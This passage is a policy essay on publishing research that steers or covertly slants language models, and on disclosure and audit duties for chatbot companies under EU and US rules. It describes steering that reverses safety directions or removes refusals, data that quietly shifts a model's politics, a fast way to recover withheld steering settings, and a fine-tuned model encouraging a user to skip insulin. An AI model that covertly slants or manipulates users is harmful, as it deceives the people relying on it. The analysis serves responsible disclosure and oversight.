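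Researchers might accept review before publication. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports an autumn 2019 survey of 524 people with papers at two leading machine learning conferences. Of these, 59 per cent supported such review for work with some chance of a harmful impact. They also rated, from 0 to 3, how much they trusted various organisations to shape AI in the public interest. Scientific associations averaged more than 2, while the American military averaged 0.73 among respondents working in the United States. A review body run by scientific associations would therefore probably get more cooperation than one run by a security agency. The survey predates ChatGPT, and only 17 per cent of the people invited took part.

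### What impact statements achieve

Conferences already ask authors to consider misuse, but they require little. Ball and Hackemann quote the 2026 guidelines of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which require an impact statement. Authors may use a standard sentence instead of a discussion if their paper's implications are already well established for the field. Later instructions encourage authors to consider particular risks, but Ball and Hackemann think that allowing the standard sentence discourages serious reflection.

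They also cite a 2022 analysis by Ashurst and colleagues of the impact statements at NeurIPS 2020, another leading conference, which found that most authors treated the subject superficially and wrote more about benefits than harms. Interviews by Do and colleagues in 2023 suggest one reason. Computer scientists accepted that they should consider unintended consequences but rarely did so, partly because academic culture rewards fast progress.

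A statement of purpose written after the experiments can justify the decision to run them, but it cannot help anyone make that decision. Grinbaum and Adomaitis describe an earlier example from biology, a 2005 study that reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus. Late in the revision of the paper, when the virus already existed, the researchers added that the fundamental purpose was to protect public health, although they also said historical curiosity had driven them.

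Several steering papers from autumn 2026 include more than a boilerplate warning about risk. Ogasawara and colleagues warn that steering vectors could manipulate a model's output in ways users would find hard to detect, and that better control does not by itself make a model safer. Morise notes that someone can reverse a direction that improves safety. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that a method for finding effective interventions could push a model towards undesirable behaviour. The table compares these warnings with what the researchers did about them, and adds Graham and colleagues' paper on slanted datasets.

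| Work | Risk the authors name | What they release or recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Ogasawara and colleagues | manipulation that users can hardly detect | code for the whole pipeline |
| Hundia and colleagues | steering towards undesirable behaviour | code, prompts and analysis, but no vectors or exact settings that could weaken safeguards |
| Riedler and colleagues | steering that is harder to constrain than prompting | code and data promised once a venue accepts the paper |
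| Nguyen and colleagues | manipulated outputs and bypassed safeguards | documentation of intended use, limits and misuse risks with any release |
| Morise | a safety direction with its sign reversed | standard safeguards, such as checks on finished replies |
| Graham and colleagues | slanted data that passes moderation | training data, test questions and scripts, but no fine-tuned weights or hosted models |

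The papers that name a risk do not follow a consistent policy on release and disclosure. Ogasawara and colleagues describe covert manipulation most clearly, and they also provide an end-to-end pipeline. Providing it may be the right decision, but their statement doesn't explain why the benefits outweigh the risk. Graham and colleagues explicitly judge that the benefits of disclosure outweigh the risk. Morise's safeguards would work for a company that runs a chatbot, but a person who steers a private copy of a model can leave them out.

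A general warning can also leave out the most relevant misuse. Riedler and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise ambiguous questions about images from a model's activations, such as what "the man" is holding when the picture shows several men. They used it to steer the model towards asking for clarification only when needed. Compared with steering and prompting on every question, this raised the average share of appropriate replies from 59 to 77 per cent. In principle, a classifier could also switch on a political slant for one subject and leave other answers unchanged, which would make the slant harder to find. Their ethics statement covers harmful content and weakened safeguards but not selective steering of this kind.

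### Withholding parts that others can rebuild

Hundia and colleagues withheld the settings that a misuser would want, but their own method shows how quickly someone could recover them. With 22 layers and five strengths to try, a full search would have taken 110 runs for each behaviour. Their shortcut gives each training example a position along the steering vector and measures how well the positive and negative examples separate at each layer:

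d′ = |average positive position − average negative position| / √(½ × (variance of positive positions + variance of negative positions))

If the two groups average +1 and −1 and the denominator is 0.65, then d′ = 2 / 0.65 ≈ 3.1. A higher d′ means the groups are more clearly separated. The calculation reuses the activations from building the vector, so it requires no further runs of the model.

Trying five strengths at only the three highest-scoring layers takes 15 runs instead of 110. On multiple-choice questions, this shorter search recovered a median of 97 per cent of the improvement from the full search. In free text, it recovered a median of 100 per cent when the researchers built the vectors from averages over whole replies. Anyone who can run the released code can therefore find a good setting with modest effort. Withholding the settings still makes sense, because it adds little work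 for other researchers and stops people who could only copy a finished file.

Graham and colleagues' restriction on releasing their trained models prevents less misuse than it seems to, because they released the training data, which is mainly what a misuser needs. The restriction also affects only the smaller open-weight Gemma models. They could not have published their GPT-4.1 models anyway, because they trained them through OpenAI's service, which keeps the weights.

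### Matching the release to the risk

Researchers can release everything, report how well their method works in both directions, withhold finished vectors or datasets, give access only to approved users, or delay publication. They can combine these choices, and the right combination depends on what they have made.

Readers can tell whether a steering method favours good or bad uses if a report covers tests in both directions. Ogasawara and colleagues reported some tests of this kind when they measured steering curves for several traits in Llama 2. The effect of the power-seeking vector levelled off below a strength of about −0.6 and peaked at about 0.5. Morise's safety scores come from steering towards harmless replies, so readers learn that the reverse is possible but not how well it would work. A useful report would give the effect of equally strong steering in each direction, the coherence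 of the text, any change in refusals and the result of a plain prompt. It would show misusers which harmful direction is most promising, but it could omit the exact settings and the harmful replies.

In 2019, OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 by publishing the model in stages over nine months, which gave outsiders time to study the smaller versions first. That August, before OpenAI had released the full model, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published a replication and estimated the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing. A delay restricts access only until another group repeats the work, which can take a few minutes for a steering vector.

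For a general algorithm, full release with a report on steering in both directions is usually best, because other researchers can then find the algorithm's faults and use it to study or correct slanted models. Full release also gives some misusers finer control than a prompt would, but withholding only the code would hardly prevent this, and restricting the paper to approved readers would exclude far more honest researchers than propagandists. Researchers can publish a finished vector for politeness, but should withhold one that reliably removes a model's refusals, since people without technical skills could use it. Delaying release is worthwhile only if the algorithm exposes a particular weakness that a provider can fix in the meantime.

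The contents of a partisan dataset need closer review. Releasing openly partisan arguments does little harm and gives auditors a common test, but data that looks harmless and shifts a model's politics is riskier. Graham and colleagues' results on food safety show why reviewers should examine each dataset separately. They trained GPT-4.1 on three versions of a set of 100 answers and measured how strongly the resulting models challenged dangerous delusions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

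The original model scored 0.74. Training on false, pseudoscientific answers reduced the score to 0.10, and the model encouraged a user who was skipping insulin. That training also lowered its score on school mathematics by 16 percentage points, so a provider could have noticed the problem. Training on accurate answers in the tone of a wellness magazine reduced the original score to 0.58 without lowering the mathematics score. The second dataset does less damage, but a fact-checker would find nothing false in it, and a test of ability would not reveal the change.

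Managed access suits such hidden-effect datasets better than it suits the algorithms. Companies that offer fine-tuning could receive the datasets first, with a fixed period to test their defences, and approved auditors could use them afterwards. The public paper would include the results for both political directions and a few examples. However, independent researchers, such as two of the people who made these datasets, may find it hard to get approval. Managed access also fails if the paper includes the full instructions for generating the data, because Graham and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 write their answers and another team could do the same. If the paper must include those instructions so that others can check the work, withholding the examples gains only a little time, and full release may be the more honest choice.

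The most sensible policy for a persuasion reward model is to withhold the finished model and give managed access to it. The training conversations need the same protection, since anyone who has them can train another reward model. A paper about the model can still explain the method and report its effect on people. It should cover arguments on both sides of each issue, true and false claims, and what happens when someone uses the model to select the least persuasive reply. That last test matters because a provider could use the model this way to reduce unwanted persuasion.

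An online scoring service would let auditors use the model without downloading it. An auditor comparing 1,000 pairs of replies needs 2,000 scores. Someone who scores 12 candidate replies per turn in 10,000 six-turn conversations needs 720,000. A quota could therefore allow the audit but make the larger use difficult. Users might open several accounts or train a copy of the model on the scores, so the service would also have to check identities and watch for unusual patterns.

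If the reward model is kept secret, large companies can still train their own, and they are the organisations most able to misuse one. Outsiders would have nothing comparable to study. This is a serious argument for releasing the model in full, but it supports access for independent researchers more than a public download. Delaying the release would not help much unless someone used the time to find a defence.

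In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, 84 per cent of researchers said authors must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22 per cent said the same about the trained model. Publishing how a persuasion scorer works while restricting access to the scorer would fit these views.

### Duties for companies that run chatbots

Rules on publishing steering methods do not affect a company that slants its own product. The simplest remedy is to publish the system prompt. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its Claude apps, and xAI promised to publish Grok's after the failure of May 2025. A public prompt lets anyone spot an instruction to promote one political claim. Harmful instructions are harder to spot when their wording is bland. For example, none of the lines xAI blamed for Grok's praise of Hitler mentioned him. Readers of the prompt also cannot tell whether the company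 slants the model through fine-tuning, steering vectors or the selection of replies, and they cannot easily confirm that the published prompt is the one in use.

Companies should also publish a dated record of each prompt and model version. Auditors would then know when to repeat their paired questions, and whether a new answer came from a change or from chance. Companies sometimes have to act within minutes to stop harmful output, so they could publish urgent changes after making them. Small changes are frequent, and a log that listed them all without explanation would be hard to use. The most important entries would be changes that affect political answers, refusals or the sources a model relies on.

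Auditors need more than public documents. Ball and Hackemann note that the EU's AI Act already makes providers disclose training methods and data to the authorities, and suggest extending this duty. Auditors can sign confidentiality agreements to protect companies' legitimate secrets. They should have access to the version of the model that ordinary users see and permission to pose as different kinds of users, because models adapt their political answers to the person asking. Ball and Hackemann suggest that passing an independent audit could give a company a competitive advantage.

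Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has also prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

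This ban is narrower than Ball and Hackemann's description of EU law as outlawing practices that could manipulate public opinion. There would be a strong case against a chatbot that secretly urged people to stop taking their medicine. A slight political lean would be much harder to prosecute, because the authorities would have to connect it to changed decisions and significant harm. The effect in the eight-week experiment was too small to show that any particular person had voted or acted differently. The Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so it does not regulate the study of steering.

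The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, covers the risk at an earlier stage. Developers can voluntarily sign it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter, which applies to the most powerful models, requires signatories to always assess the risks of harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Signatories also report to the European Commission's AI Office how they intend a model to behave, including its system prompt and the topics it should refuse. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Act gave the Commission power to enforce the Act's duties from 2 August 2026, including against companies that did not sign the code.

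This is the closest existing rule to the disclosure needed for covert bias, but it has large gaps. The reports go to officials, not users. The chapter addresses large-scale manipulation, so a company could conclude that a mild slant falls below the threshold. It also does not cover small open-weight models, such as the altered Llama models that the Russian network CopyCop very likely used.

American rules apply more narrowly but address politics more explicitly. The executive order of July 2025 requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow the principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Their developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user has asked for them or can readily see them. A company can meet the requirement to disclose such judgements by sharing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations, and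 agencies should avoid demanding model weights. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance on writing these principles into federal contracts.

The exception for visible judgements is sensible because it treats an openly partisan chatbot more leniently than one that hides its slant. Other parts of the order are less even-handed. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma but gives no comparable example from the right. Ball and Hackemann count the Trump administration's pressure on companies to remove instructions about diversity as an attempt to influence models politically. They think the US Constitution would probably prevent the government from censoring AI companies by law. The government has more freedom as a customer to choose what it buys, and a company may not want to maintain a separate model for the government.

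Agencies also need a way to measure neutrality. Of the four models in both Anthropic's test and the audit by Phan and colleagues, GPT-5 scored lowest for even-handedness in Anthropic's test but highest for even tone in the audit. An agency could therefore favour a supplier by its choice of test. It could reduce this risk by naming the test in the contract and publishing the questions after the audit, so that rival bidders and outside researchers could repeat the audit.
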